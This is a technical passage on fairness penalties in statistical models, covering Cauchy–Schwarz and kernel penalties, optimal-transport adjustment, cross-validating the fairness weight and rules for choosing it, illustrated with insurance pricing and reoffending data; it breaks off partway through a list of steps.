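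None of these experiments included a mutual-information penalty. The closest method they included was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the model's prediction. The results support targeting averages directly when averages are the goal, but they do not show how much accuracy an information penalty would have lost on the same tasks.

Results on the crime data are hard to compare across papers because researchers divide the communities differently. Steinberg and colleagues divide them by whether they have a Black majority. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) splits them into groups of 962 and 1,032, based on the share of African-American residents. A smaller loss of fit in one paper may simply reflect groups that differ less.

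### Cauchy–Schwarz, kernel and maximal-correlation penalties

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence compares two groups' distributions of predictions, p and q, by how much they overlap:

D = −ln [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ].

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two groups' predictions is zero when their distributions are identical and has no upper limit. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by averaging the similarity between pairs of predictions, within each group and across groups, so the estimate needs no auxiliary classifier during training. The experiments cover only binary classification with two groups.

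They argue that the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is better than one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups because, for normal distributions, it gives a smaller value and therefore a "tighter bound". This argument is weak, because the two measures are equal when the groups have the same spread, and the Cauchy–Schwarz value is not always smaller when the spreads differ. It is smaller when the averages are equal and one standard deviation is twice the other, at 0.22 compared with 0.32 or 0.81 for Kullback–Leibler, depending on the order of the groups. But if the first group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz value is 3.42 and the Kullback–Leibler value from the first group to the second is 2.32.

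A smaller value would not make a penalty more effective. Mutual information averages each group's divergence from the overall distribution, so it differs from the divergence between two groups. In the worked model with b = 0.5, mutual information is 0.111 nats, while the other two measures are both 0.5.

The experimental evidence is stronger but mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues included a mutual-information penalty of the kind Kamishima introduced in their experiments. The gap below is the percentage-point difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

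| Classification task and attribute | Gap: no penalty | Gap: mutual information | Gap: Cauchy–Schwarz | Accuracy: no penalty | Accuracy: mutual information | Accuracy: Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult data), gender | 16.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 85.6% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| Income (ACS data), gender | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), race | 17.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.6% |

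On both income datasets, mutual information left the smaller gap but lost more accuracy. On the reoffending data, the pattern reversed. These results are single points on each method's frontier, and a different weight could have moved either one, so the paper's trade-off curves are more informative. At most levels of accuracy, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty left the smallest gap. On the Adult data, its gap rose sharply only when accuracy reached about 85%, whereas the mutual-information penalty's gap did so at about 82%.

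The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also did better on a measure related to separation. Among people in the Adult data who truly had high incomes, the gap between men and women in positive predictions grew from 8.4 to 12.5 points under the mutual-information penalty, but fell by almost three quarters under the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty. However, the mutual-information penalty tested here targeted independence. The paper did not test a conditional penalty, which targets separation and would have been a more relevant comparison.

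Kernel penalties measure dependence by comparing how similar two people's predictions are with how similar their sensitive attributes are. The best known is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The kernel is the function that defines similarity, and it determines which kinds of dependence the criterion detects. With linear kernels the criterion reduces to the squared covariance described above, while with suitable flexible kernels for both variables it is zero only when the predictions and the sensitive attribute are independent. The flexible version compares every pair of people, and Petrulionyte and colleagues note that their largest task, with 66,666 training cases, would need a table of about 4.4 billion entries. Lee and colleagues used a closely related measure, distance covariance, for insurance prices.

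Maximal correlation is the highest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the attribute. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the prediction and the attribute are independent. In the earlier example of premiums that are high for the youngest and oldest drivers, the ordinary correlation with age is 0, but the maximal correlation is 1 because distance from age 50 predicts the premium perfectly. Like mutual information, maximal correlation does not depend on the size of the difference in premiums. It suits continuous attributes, but the analyst has to search for the two functions again whenever the predictions change.

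### Reshaping predictions by optimal transport

Another approach trains an ordinary model first and then changes its predictions. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. A 2020 paper by Chzhen and colleagues, *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters*, used it to find the most accurate regression that satisfies independence exactly. Feng and colleagues restate the result as a formula. For two groups that make up shares r₀ and r₁ of the population, a person at percentile u of their own group receives the prediction

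r₀Q₀(u) + r₁Q₁(u),

where Q₀(u) and Q₁(u) are the two groups' original predictions at that percentile. Suppose the 80th percentile of premiums is £700 in one group and £900 in the other. If the groups are equal in size, drivers at the 80th percentile of either group pay £800. If the cheaper group makes up 90% of drivers, they pay £720.

The formula assumes that the original model is the best possible predictor and that its predictions vary continuously within each group. It also requires knowing the person's group at the time of prediction. Recalibration, the method in the earlier table, approximates the same solution on a grid of possible predictions. Chzhen and colleagues prove an upper bound on its expected fairness violation that shrinks as the adjustment data grow, whatever the quality of the original model. The adjustment requires data on people's inputs and groups but not their outcomes,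 so an insurer could use data from new customers who have not yet had time to make a claim.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for partial fairness that does not need to know a person's group at prediction time. The method estimates how likely the person is to belong to each group and uses that estimate along with the original prediction. The paper also shows that guessing the group and applying the formula above generally fails to achieve fairness.

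They also compare two penalties that affect individuals differently. The squared Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the groups' predictions are, and it moves everyone's prediction part of the way towards the fair one. Total variation depends only on how much of the two distributions fails to overlap, so moving two predictions closer together does not reduce the penalty unless they become equal. Under that penalty, some people's predictions become equal to those of people in the other group, while other people's do not move at all. Mutual information does not depend on the distance between predictions either.

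In regression experiments on the crime data and on data from 20,649 law students, the new method matched or beat two recent competitors that also work without group membership. The Wasserstein penalty gave better trade-offs than the total variation penalty, even when the researchers measured unfairness by total variation. The theory covers only two groups.

Charpentier and colleagues require equality only at chosen points. For example, an insurer could require that the same share of each group pay less than £400, and likewise for £600 and £900, without constraining the rest of the distribution. This suits rules that refer to particular points, such as the European Union's pay-transparency directive, which requires employers to report median and quartile gaps. Disparities can persist between or beyond the chosen points, and the researchers warn that a company could choose points that hide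 them.

They prove that the expected violation at the chosen points is at most a constant times (√(1/N) + K²/N), where N is the number of people in the adjustment data and K is the number of possible predictions on the grid. A violation can never exceed 1, so this bound can be uninformative in small samples. Their crime experiment reserved about 400 communities for adjustment, and their default grid has 201 values, which makes the second term about 100 before multiplying by the constant. With the smaller grid they recommend, K = N^(1/3), the second term would be about 0.14.

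| Method | What it makes equal | Group needed when predicting? |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein barycentre | The whole distribution of predictions | Yes |
| Recalibration | The whole distribution, on a grid | Yes, in its main version |
| Relaxed fair regression | The whole distribution, to a chosen degree | No |
| Localised parity | Shares below chosen cut-offs | Yes |

All four methods target independence or a weaker version of it. Their fairness requirements do not involve the true outcome, so the methods can use adjustment data without outcomes but cannot target separation or sufficiency. The barycentre formula has no simple counterpart for separation. An insurer, for example, would need to know where a driver ranks among drivers with the same eventual claims, but it does not know those claims when it sets the premium.

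Reshaping predictions can make the other criteria worse, as enforcing exact independence did in the worked model. In that model, a partial adjustment that leaves about a third of the original unfairness would satisfy separation, but only because of its particular distributions.

### Choosing a penalty

The case for an information penalty in regression is strongest when the goal is separation. Conditional mutual information handles a continuous outcome without sorting people into bands, works with more than two groups, and does not require knowing a person's group at prediction time. An insurer that wants to justify its price differences by claims costs, as in the British dispute, needs a penalty that takes claims into account, which rules out all four transport methods. Berk and colleagues' penalties give more weight to pairs with similar outcomes, but they did not fully achieve separation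 in the 2020 experiments. An information penalty is also the most direct option for sufficiency, although ordinary training often makes it unnecessary.

There are more alternatives to an information penalty when the goal is independence. If the law allows the insurer to use the group when it sets prices, transport gives exact independence with the smallest possible increase in squared error, without retraining the model. If the law forbids this, an information penalty is a reasonable choice, especially for a linear model whose coefficients people need to inspect. Relaxed fair regression is an alternative when there are two groups and the insurer can accept a further adjustment to the model's output.

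A penalty on averages is better when the concern is how much more one group pays, as in Colorado's draft rule for life insurers. Mutual information does not measure the size of the gap, so it is a poor way to judge whether a model would comply with such a rule. The squared gap between group averages measures the difference directly, is convex, and needs no classifier. DPVar extends the idea to continuous attributes and curved relationships, but the results on the crime data suggest trying the covariance penalty first, since it takes less than a second.

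## Running cross-validation over the two weights

After settling on a criterion and a penalty, the analyst still has to choose λ, the weight on the penalty for large coefficients, and γ, the weight on the fairness penalty. For each pair of values, cross-validation estimates the model's error and fairness violation for people outside the training data.

### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set, typically 20% of the data, and leave it alone until step 8.
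2. Divide the rest, the training data, into five folds with the same group shares in each.
3. Choose a grid of values for λ and another for γ. Both are logarithmic, so each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the grid for γ also includes 0.
4. For each pair (λ, γ) and each fold, train the regression on the other four folds and predict the outcomes in the fold left out.
5. Record the mean squared error in that fold and the violation in nats, using an audit classifier.
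6. For each pair, average the five errors and the five violations, and keep the separate fold values.
7. Choose a pair and train the regression again with it, on all the training data.
8. Measure the error and the violation of this final model on the test set, once.

Lee and colleagues follow nearly the same order for neural networks. They use a single 70/30 split of the training data when they vary the fairness weight, because training on five folds would take longer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) also tries a grid of fairness weights, retrains on the full training set and evaluates the result once on the test set.

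Random folds can leave very few members of a small group in one fold. If 50 of 1,000 drivers belong to a minority group, each of five folds holds ten of them on average, but six or fourteen would not be unusual. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) keep the shares of both the group and the outcome equal across folds in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes*. Their outcomes are classes, but for a regression the analyst can sort the outcomes into, say, four bands and spread each combination of group and band evenly over the folds. Every pair of weights should use the same folds, so that differences between pairs don't come from having different people in the held-out data. Any other step fitted to the data, such as scaling the inputs, has to use only the four training folds.

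**The grid for γ.** Since γ has no universal scale, the analyst has to find the right range for each dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest starting near the ratio of the baseline model's loss to its penalty, where the baseline is the model with a fairness weight of zero. In the worked model the baseline's mean squared error is 0.75 and its violation is about 0.125 nats, so the ratio is 6. A grid that runs from a hundredth of this to ten times as much is

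0, 0.06, 0.2, 0.6, 2, 6, 20, 60.

The group coefficient b then goes from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.016 at γ = 60, which covers almost the whole frontier.

The ratio must use the violation, I(S;A), rather than the penalty, −H(A|S), which is negative. It also becomes too large to be useful when the baseline violation is close to zero, as it would be for sufficiency on the two datasets of Steinberg and colleagues, but the penalty is of little use for a model that already meets the criterion.

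A grid can still be too short. In the crime experiment of Petrulionyte and colleagues, the strictest selection rule gave the largest weight in the grid in all five splits for one of their two methods, and in three of five for the other. When this happens, a better weight may lie beyond the grid, so the analyst should extend the grid and train again. In their larger benchmark, they began with eight values from 0 to 5,000 and added up to four more based on the validation results.

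The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly with the number of fairness weights. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* uses one weight for each group, and ten values for each of three groups would make 1,000 combinations. Its method instead draws combinations at random, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. In its simulations, which were on classification, accuracy and unfairness varied less from run to run when the search drew more combinations. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so a random search on that scale needs to include the unpenalised model as a separate candidate.

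An audit classifier tested on the same people it was trained on will overstate the violation, because it finds patterns in noise. Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst splits the held-out fold in two, trains the classifier on one half, scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Petrulionyte and colleagues do the same with the network that estimates their fairness measure. If a fold is too small to split, the analyst can pool the held-out predictions from all five folds and cross-fit on those, but this mixes predictions from five slightly different regressions and gives only one estimate of the violation for each pair of weights.

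For separation, the extra classifier that estimates H(A|Y) needs training only once per fold, because λ and γ don't affect it. Any error in its estimate shifts the violation of every (λ, γ) pair by the same amount, so it cannot change how the pairs rank on violation.

Lee and colleagues considered other fairness measures for this step. They rejected the gap in averages because it misses differences in spread. They also rejected p-values from tests of independence because, with enough data, even a trivial dependence is statistically significant, so an analyst who waits for a large p-value will make γ too large. They chose the average divergence of each group's predictions from everyone's, weighted by group size. They call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals I(S;A).

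Because every pair of weights uses the same folds, the analyst can compare two pairs fold by fold and see whether one is better in all five or only on average. If the values differ a lot between folds, it helps to repeat the whole procedure with new random folds. In *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025), which studies linear regressions limited to a few inputs, settings chosen by repeated five-fold cross-validation had a test error 3.1% lower on average than settings chosen by a single round. Those experiments considered only prediction error.

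If the objective sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, the analyst has to raise both weights by 25% for the final fit, which trains on five folds instead of four.

### Tuning λ first, or both weights together

Steinberg and colleagues describe λ as chosen by cross-validation, and in their experiments they varied γ with everything else held constant. They wanted to draw a curve for each penalty and compare the curves, so they did not need to recommend a value of γ. Lee and colleagues also tune the other settings at a fairness weight of zero and then hold them fixed, partly so that any change in the results comes from the fairness weight alone.

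Tuning one weight at a time requires training fewer models. With ten values of λ, twelve of γ (including zero) and five folds, the joint search trains 600 regressions. Tuning λ first, with γ = 0, takes 50, and varying γ afterwards takes another 55, since the models at γ = 0 are already trained. The difference may be minutes for a linear regression, but it can make the joint search infeasible for a large neural network.

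The drawback is that the best λ at γ = 0 may not be the best at other values of γ. Suppose an insurer has hundreds of postcode columns and few claims. At γ = 0, a large λ helps because it shrinks the noisy postcode coefficients. A large γ shrinks many of the same coefficients, because postcodes reveal the group. The old λ is then too large, and it still shrinks the coefficients on mileage and driving record, which makes the predictions worse without making them fairer. In the worked model, which ignores estimation noise, so that λ has no benefit, setting λ to 0.1 lowers R² by about 0.005 at a violation of 0.031 nats, as much as γ = 0.5 lowered it in the earlier table.

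λ can also change the violation directly. In their experiments with the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty on census data, a classification task, Liu and colleagues searched over both weights. Raising the parameter weight from 0.001 to 10 reduced the gap between men and women in positive predictions from 7.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The fairness weight was far more powerful: raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points. Still, an analyst who chooses γ first and then adjusts λ to lower the error may undo part of the improvement in fairness. Lee and colleagues do tune their other settings again, with the penalty switched on, just before the final test. Anyone who follows them should measure the violation again on held-out training data before opening the test set.

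A fixed λ can also distort comparisons between penalties. Petrulionyte and colleagues tried up to 90 combinations of fairness weight and other settings for each of their neural methods on each benchmark task. For the simple covariance penalty, they followed its published procedure, which picks λ once from seven values by squared error and then tries 25 positive fairness weights. The covariance penalty still did well on the crime data, so fixing λ doesn't always do much harm.

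A reasonable compromise is to find the best λ at γ = 0 and then try that value, a tenth of it and ten times it at each positive γ. In the example above this takes 215 regressions instead of 600. The analyst should keep the results for every pair and discard only those that another pair beats on both error and violation. Keeping just the λ with the smallest error at each γ could throw away a pair with almost the same error and a much smaller violation.

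### Why prediction error alone cannot choose γ

Ordinary cross-validation picks the setting with the lowest held-out error. This works for λ, whose purpose is to lower that error. But it nearly always picks a value of γ close to zero, and the worked model shows why.

The true coefficient on the group is 0.5, but the insurer has to estimate it from n = 300 drivers. The noise in the claims has a variance of 0.75, so the estimate has a variance of v = 0.75/300 = 0.0025 around 0.5. With a fairness weight of γ, the fitted coefficient is the estimate multiplied by

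w = 1/(1 + γ/2).

This is the same formula as before, with the estimate in place of the true 0.5. On new drivers, the expected error above the unavoidable 0.75 is

0.25(1 − w)² + w²v.

The first term is the error from shrinking the coefficient away from its true value, and the second is the error from estimating it imperfectly. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = 0.25/(0.25 + v). Since 1/w = 1 + γ/2, it follows that

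γ = 2v/0.25 = 0.02.

| γ | Expected error on new drivers | Information b²/2, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75250 | 0.1250 |
| 0.02 | 0.75248 | 0.1225 |
| 0.2 | 0.75413 | 0.1033 |
| 2 | 0.81313 | 0.0313 |

The last column uses the average fitted coefficient. The weight with the lowest error removes only 2% of the information. It lowers the error by about 0.00002, too little for cross-validation on 300 drivers to detect.

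The chosen weight gets closer to zero as the sample grows, because v shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 30,000 drivers, the best γ for prediction is 0.0002. A weight of γ = 2, which halves the coefficient, would minimise prediction error only if v were 0.25, which corresponds to a sample of three drivers.

In its effect on prediction error, the fairness penalty in this model is just a parameter penalty on one coefficient, and its best weight depends on how noisy the estimate is relative to the size of the true effect. *Cross-regularization* (2025) notes the same dependence on the noise-to-signal ratio for linear models in general. If the true coefficient were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the best γ for prediction at n = 300 would be 2v/0.0025 = 2, a hundred times larger. Choosing γ by held-out error therefore perversely favors a strong fairness penalty when the group hardly affects the predictions,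 and almost none when it affects them a great deal.

When an error-only search selects a sizeable γ, λ may be too small. If nothing else restrains noisy coefficients, the fairness penalty will partly restrain them. Searching over λ as well usually removes most of the fairness penalty's apparent benefit.

Experiments with other penalties agree with the calculation. In the census experiment of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was highest at the smallest fairness weight shown, 0.0001, and the gap between groups was smallest at 0.05. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending and measured error by the ranked probability score, for which lower is better. The score was best with no penalty, at 0.2152, so a search by error alone would have chosen no penalty. At a weight of 10 on one of their penalties, the score was 0.2169, less than 1% worse, while the mutual information between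 the prediction and the defendant's sex, ethnicity and age fell from 0.194 to 0.050.

Cross-validation also cannot reveal whether the recorded outcomes are wrong, because the held-out cases come from the same records. Choosing the weights by held-out fairness alone would fail too, because charging everyone the same premium would score best on independence or separation. The analyst needs the held-out results for both fit and fairness, and a rule for weighing one against the other.

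### Searching over every setting at once

λ and γ are hyperparameters, settings that the analyst fixes before training. More complex models have many others, such as the number of trees in a random forest, and these also affect fairness. Researchers have therefore built searches that vary all the settings together and score each model on both accuracy and fairness. Most of this work is on classification.

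An early example is Fairband, by Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*. It scores each model on validation data by

α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness,

and saves computation by dropping weak candidates early. In its widest round it trains 81 random configurations on about 1% of the training data, keeps the best 27, trains those on about 4%, and continues until one is left, trained on everything. Cruz and colleagues ran it on four datasets with five types of model and compared it with the same search guided by accuracy alone. On test data the fairness score was 35 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and predictive performance was 5.6 points lower. The paper's headline figures are relative, a 92.9% gain for a 7.3% loss, and the gain looks so large partly because the accuracy-only search had found very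 unfair models. The gain on the smallest dataset was also much less secure, since the fairness score there fell from 97 on the validation data to 42 on the test data.

When Cruz and colleagues added a dedicated fairness method to the candidates for one dataset, Fairband chose an ordinary neural network or decision tree more often than the dedicated method. This result, like the random forest results in the earlier table, is a reason to include the type of model in the search. Dropping configurations early is riskier when λ is among the settings. A large λ helps most when data are scarce, so rounds that train on 1% of the data can eliminate a small λ that would have performed best on the full training set. Fairband limits this risk by also running rounds that start with more data, including one that trains five configurations on the full set.

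Fairband uses one fairness measure at a time. Robertson and colleagues argue that this can hide violations of other measures, and their framework, ManyFairHPO, treats each measure as a separate objective. They compared searches that optimized accuracy and one fairness measure with searches that optimized accuracy and four fairness measures at once. Two of the four correspond to separation or part of it, one corresponds to independence, and one compares individuals with similar outcomes. Each search evaluated 1,000 configurations, and they repeated it with ten random seeds for three model types on five datasets.

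The conflicts were uneven. For random forests on law school data, satisfying the individual measure worsened the group measures about twice as much as satisfying the group measures worsened the individual one. On reoffending data, the search for independence found models that did better on the other three measures than the models found by searching for those measures directly. A complete search for a measure would have found the best model on that measure, so 1,000 evaluations were evidently too few.

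Robertson and colleagues also compare this approach with constrained search, in which the analyst fixes a limit on unfairness in advance and looks only at models that meet it. They accept that constrained search is more efficient when the analyst knows the right measure and an achievable limit, but they think analysts rarely know both, especially when several measures conflict. They also point out that an analyst can still apply a limit after exploring the whole range.

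Newer systems widen the search further. *FairRF* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, to vary both a random forest's settings and the training data. Its evaluation covers 26 competing methods in 11 scenarios. *VirnyFlow* (2025) extends the search to the whole process of building a model, including how to fill in missing values. It warns that exploring tens of thousands of variants requires distributed computing and early pruning. *HAMLET4Fairness* lets users restrict the search with their knowledge of the problem, and criticises existing tools for poor evaluation protocols.

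A linear regression with an information penalty rarely needs this method, because a grid over two weights is small enough to search completely. The analyst can still measure several criteria by estimating all three information quantities from the held-out predictions, without retraining, whichever one the penalty targets.

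## Choosing one fairness weight from the cross-validated results

Cross-validation gives an error and a violation for each fairness weight, and the analyst then has to choose one weight. Analysts use several rules, which can lead to very different choices from the same results. The table shows illustrative results for the worked model, with a standard error of 0.012 for each R² and 0.008 nats for each information figure.

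| γ | R² | Mean squared error | Information, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.760 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.8125 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.545 | 0.910 | 0.005 |

Choosing the lowest error gives γ = 0, which leaves the violation as it was.

### Limiting the violation or the loss of fit

With a tolerance, the analyst sets the largest acceptable violation and chooses the most accurate model within it. At a tolerance of 0.05 nats, the models at γ = 2 and γ = 8 both qualify, and γ = 2 has the lower error. Adding two standard errors to its violation gives 0.047 nats, which is still within the tolerance. A tolerance keeps the fairness requirement the same when the insurer collects more data or improves the model. However, it ignores how much accuracy is lost, so if only a flat premium met the limit, the rule would select it.

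A coarse grid also loses more accuracy than necessary under this rule. In the worked model, a γ of about 1.2 would just meet the tolerance with an R² of 0.608, compared with 0.594 at γ = 2. The analyst should train a few more models between the last weight that fails and the first that passes.

With an accuracy floor, the analyst instead sets the largest acceptable loss of fit and takes the fairest model within it. Michele Donini and colleagues used an early version for classification in the 2018 paper *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints*. They shortlisted every setting with at least 90% of the best cross-validated accuracy, then chose the fairest of these. In the example, 90% of the best R² is 0.5625, so the rule gives γ = 2.

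*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which is also about classification, sets the floor at 95% of an unconstrained model's accuracy. Above that floor, it minimises the average of two fairness gaps. A 95% floor also selects γ = 2 in the example, but the γ = 2 model is exactly at this floor of 0.594 (95% of 0.625), so a little sampling error could change the choice to γ = 0.5.

If no model reaches the accuracy floor, Shi and colleagues choose the most accurate candidate, however unfair it is. On their bank marketing data, the unconstrained model was 90.7% accurate, so the floor was about 86%. Four of the competing methods were 59% to 61% accurate, so their settings presumably came from this fallback.

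In regression, the analyst also has to say which measure of fit the percentage refers to. Allowing R² to fall by 5% selects γ = 2, while allowing the squared error to rise by 5% selects γ = 0.5. The difference matters most when outcomes are hard to predict, as insurance claims are. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compared seven pricing models on 100,000 motor policies. The root mean squared error ranged only from 459 to 466, while women's average premium ranged from 74% to 95% of men's. A rule allowing the root mean squared error to rise by 5% would have excluded none of the models.

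### Putting a price on information

If the decision-maker can say how much extra error is acceptable per nat removed, the analyst can multiply the nats by that rate, add the error, and choose the γ with the lowest total. At a rate of 1, the totals in the example are 0.875, 0.840, 0.844 and 0.915, so γ = 0.5 has the lowest total. It is only 0.004 below the total for γ = 2, and any rate above 1.07 would put γ = 2 ahead of γ = 0.5.

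The weight γ is the increase in squared error an analyst will accept to reduce the fairness penalty by one nat. An analyst who knows this figure can train at that γ and use cross-validation to check the result, but the figure is hard to know. The worked model measures costs in hundreds of pounds, so γ = 1 means accepting 10,000 squared pounds of error per nat, and hardly anyone has a view on whether that is reasonable.

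Weights on criteria are easier to state but can be misleading. Boonen and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find pricing models that balanced accuracy with three kinds of fairness. To choose one, they used a method called TOPSIS. It divides each criterion by the square root of its summed squares, multiplies it by a chosen weight, and measures each model's distance from two imaginary models. One has the best value found on every criterion and the other has the worst. The method selects the model with the highest

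closeness = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst).

They weighted accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness (similar prices for similar people) at 0.3 each, and counterfactual fairness (whether changing a driver's gender would change the price) at 0.1. On the larger dataset, women's average premium was 74% of men's under the most accurate model and 94% under the chosen model, whose typical error was 0.8% higher.

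With equal weights on squared error and information, TOPSIS selects γ = 8 in the example. The errors all lie between 0.75 and 0.91, so after the division they differ much less than the information values do, and error has little influence on the choice. If the analyst first subtracts the unavoidable error of 0.75, TOPSIS selects γ = 2 with the same weights.

### Rules that seem to need no judgement

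The one-standard-error rule comes from methods for choosing λ, the weight of an ordinary parameter penalty. The analyst takes the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, on the grounds that the difference between the two errors is too small to detect from the data. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021) used this range for λ in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* and credited it to the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Applied to γ, the rule gives as much fairness as possible without a clearly detectable loss of fit. In the example, R² must be at least 0.613, so the rule selects γ = 0.5.

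The weight this rule selects depends on the amount of data. The standard error would be about 0.004 with nine times as many drivers, and the rule would select γ = 0, whereas with a ninth as many it would be 0.036 and the rule would select γ = 2. A large insurer would therefore have to do less about the same disparity than a small one, which is hard to defend. The rule is reasonable for setting a minimum weight, since an insurer can hardly object to reducing the disparity when it cannot measure the resulting loss of fit.

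Some analysts choose the weight by looking for a balance between fit and fairness on a graph. Boonen and colleagues also trained a neural network with a penalty on the difference between a driver's premium and the premium predicted for a counterpart of the other gender. Using five-fold cross-validation, they plotted the loss and this difference against the weight and chose a point where both were low. The chosen weight was 1 on one dataset and 5 on the other.

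Which weight looks balanced depends on the scales of the graph and the range of weights tried. An analyst might rescale error and information to run from 0 to 1 and pick the γ with the lowest sum, which is γ = 2 in the example. If the grid had stopped at γ = 2, the same procedure would have selected γ = 0.5, even though the models had not changed.

The remaining option is to publish the whole trade-off curve and leave the choice of weight to others, as Steinberg and colleagues did in their 2020 experiments. This is the right approach for a study comparing methods. But an insurer has to charge one set of premiums, so someone still has to choose a single weight for a model in use, and the published curve can help them do so.

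| Rule | What someone must decide | γ selected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | Nothing | 0 | Ignores fairness |
| One standard error | Nothing | 0.5 | Depends on sample size |
| Price of 1 per nat | The price | 0.5 | Few people can judge the price |
| Accuracy floor of 90% | Largest loss of fit | 2 | Puts no limit on the violation |
| Tolerance of 0.05 nats | Largest violation | 2 | Puts no limit on the loss of fit |
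| Balance point | Scales and range of the graph | 2 | Changes with the grid |
| TOPSIS, equal weights | Weights on the criteria | 8 | Depends on how error is scaled |
| Publishing the curve | Nothing | None | Leaves the decision open |

A tolerance is the best of these rules when somebody has the authority to set one, because no other rule guarantees a level of fairness. The curve shows how much fit is lost at that level, and the decision-maker can reconsider the tolerance if the loss is disproportionate.

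### Two cases: reoffending and motor insurance

Lee and colleagues illustrate this choice on real data. After tuning the other settings of their neural networks, they varied only the fairness weight and averaged the results over ten random starts. Their penalties use distance covariance, which measures whether people with different sensitive attributes also tend to get different predictions. One version combines a person's sensitive attributes into a single list. The other, the "joint" version, also penalises some dependence among the attributes themselves, which changing the predictions cannot completely remove.

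They judged each weight by the divergence measure described earlier, applied to subgroups such as young Hispanic women. This measure equals the mutual information between prediction and subgroup, because both are the average over people of ln [P(s|a)/P(s)]. An analyst can therefore compare their results directly with a tolerance in nats. The measure misses any dependence on age within a band, because they grouped age into three bands to calculate it.

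The first task was to classify which defendants would reoffend, with gender, ethnicity and age as sensitive attributes. The second was a regression for the number of property damage claims on 100,000 motor policies. Its sensitive attributes were gender and ten regions, and the model could not use them as inputs. Error is again the ranked probability score. "Between" is the share of the variance in predictions that comes from differences between subgroup averages.

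| Task and weight | Combined: error | Combined: nats | Combined: between | Joint: error | Joint: nats | Joint: between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 34% | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.050 | 22% | 0.2199 | 0.029 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.2193 | 0.032 | 17% | 0.2223 | 0.021 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.2215 | 0.024 | 12% | 0.2242 | 0.019 | 8% |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.021 | 9% | 0.2265 | 0.020 | 7% |
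| Motor, 0 | 0.1192 | 0.0289 | 7.7% | 0.1192 | 0.0289 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1197 | 0.0079 | 2.0% | 0.1199 | 0.0061 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.1202 | 0.0038 | 1.0% | 0.1205 | 0.0027 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.1208 | 0.0016 | 0.5% | 0.1212 | 0.0012 | 0.4% |
| 80 | 0.1214 | 0.0008 | 0.3% | 0.1220 | 0.0007 | 0.2% |
| 150 | 0.1221 | 0.0006 | 0.2% | 0.1229 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |

Low weights achieved most of the reduction in information. In the motor regression, a weight of 10 on the combined version removed 73% of the information and raised the error by 0.4%. Raising the weight from 80 to 150 increased the error by another 0.6% and removed almost no more information. On the reoffending data, the joint version's information stopped falling at a weight of about 40 while its error kept rising, so no rule should select a higher weight. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the association between age and ethnicity.

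For reoffending, they chose weights of 25 for the combined version and 10 for the joint version, at which the two left nearly the same amount of information. They describe the choice as arbitrary, since no formal fairness requirement applied. For motor insurance they chose 40 and 30, arguing that pricing rules call for stronger assurance, but did not derive these weights from a stated limit. On the motor test data, the combined version cut the information from 0.0282 to 0.0018 nats and raised the error from 0.1225 to 0.1231. The joint version reached 0.0015 nats with an error of 0.1237. They add that a penalised network may mispredict the overall level of claims, in which case the insurer should correct the predictions so that their total matches the observed claims.

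Other rules would have led to very different weights. For the combined version on the motor data, a tolerance of 0.01 nats selects a weight of 10, while a 5% limit on the increase in error selects 150, the largest weight tested.

The reoffending results also illustrate their objection that choosing the weight by p-values makes it too high. On the test data, the combined version reduced the information by 84%, from 0.188 to 0.030 nats, yet every test of independence still gave a p-value close to zero. A second problem is that a test of whether the prediction and all the attributes are mutually independent can reject independence even for a perfectly fair model, if age and ethnicity are related in the population.

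### Stating the permitted unfairness first

Scutari and colleagues reverse the procedure. The user states how much unfairness is permissible, and the program solves for the penalty that produces it. They measure unfairness by the share of the variance in predictions that comes from the sensitive attributes. Their method for linear regression has four steps:

1. Regress each ordinary input on the sensitive attributes and keep the residuals, which are uncorrelated with those attributes.
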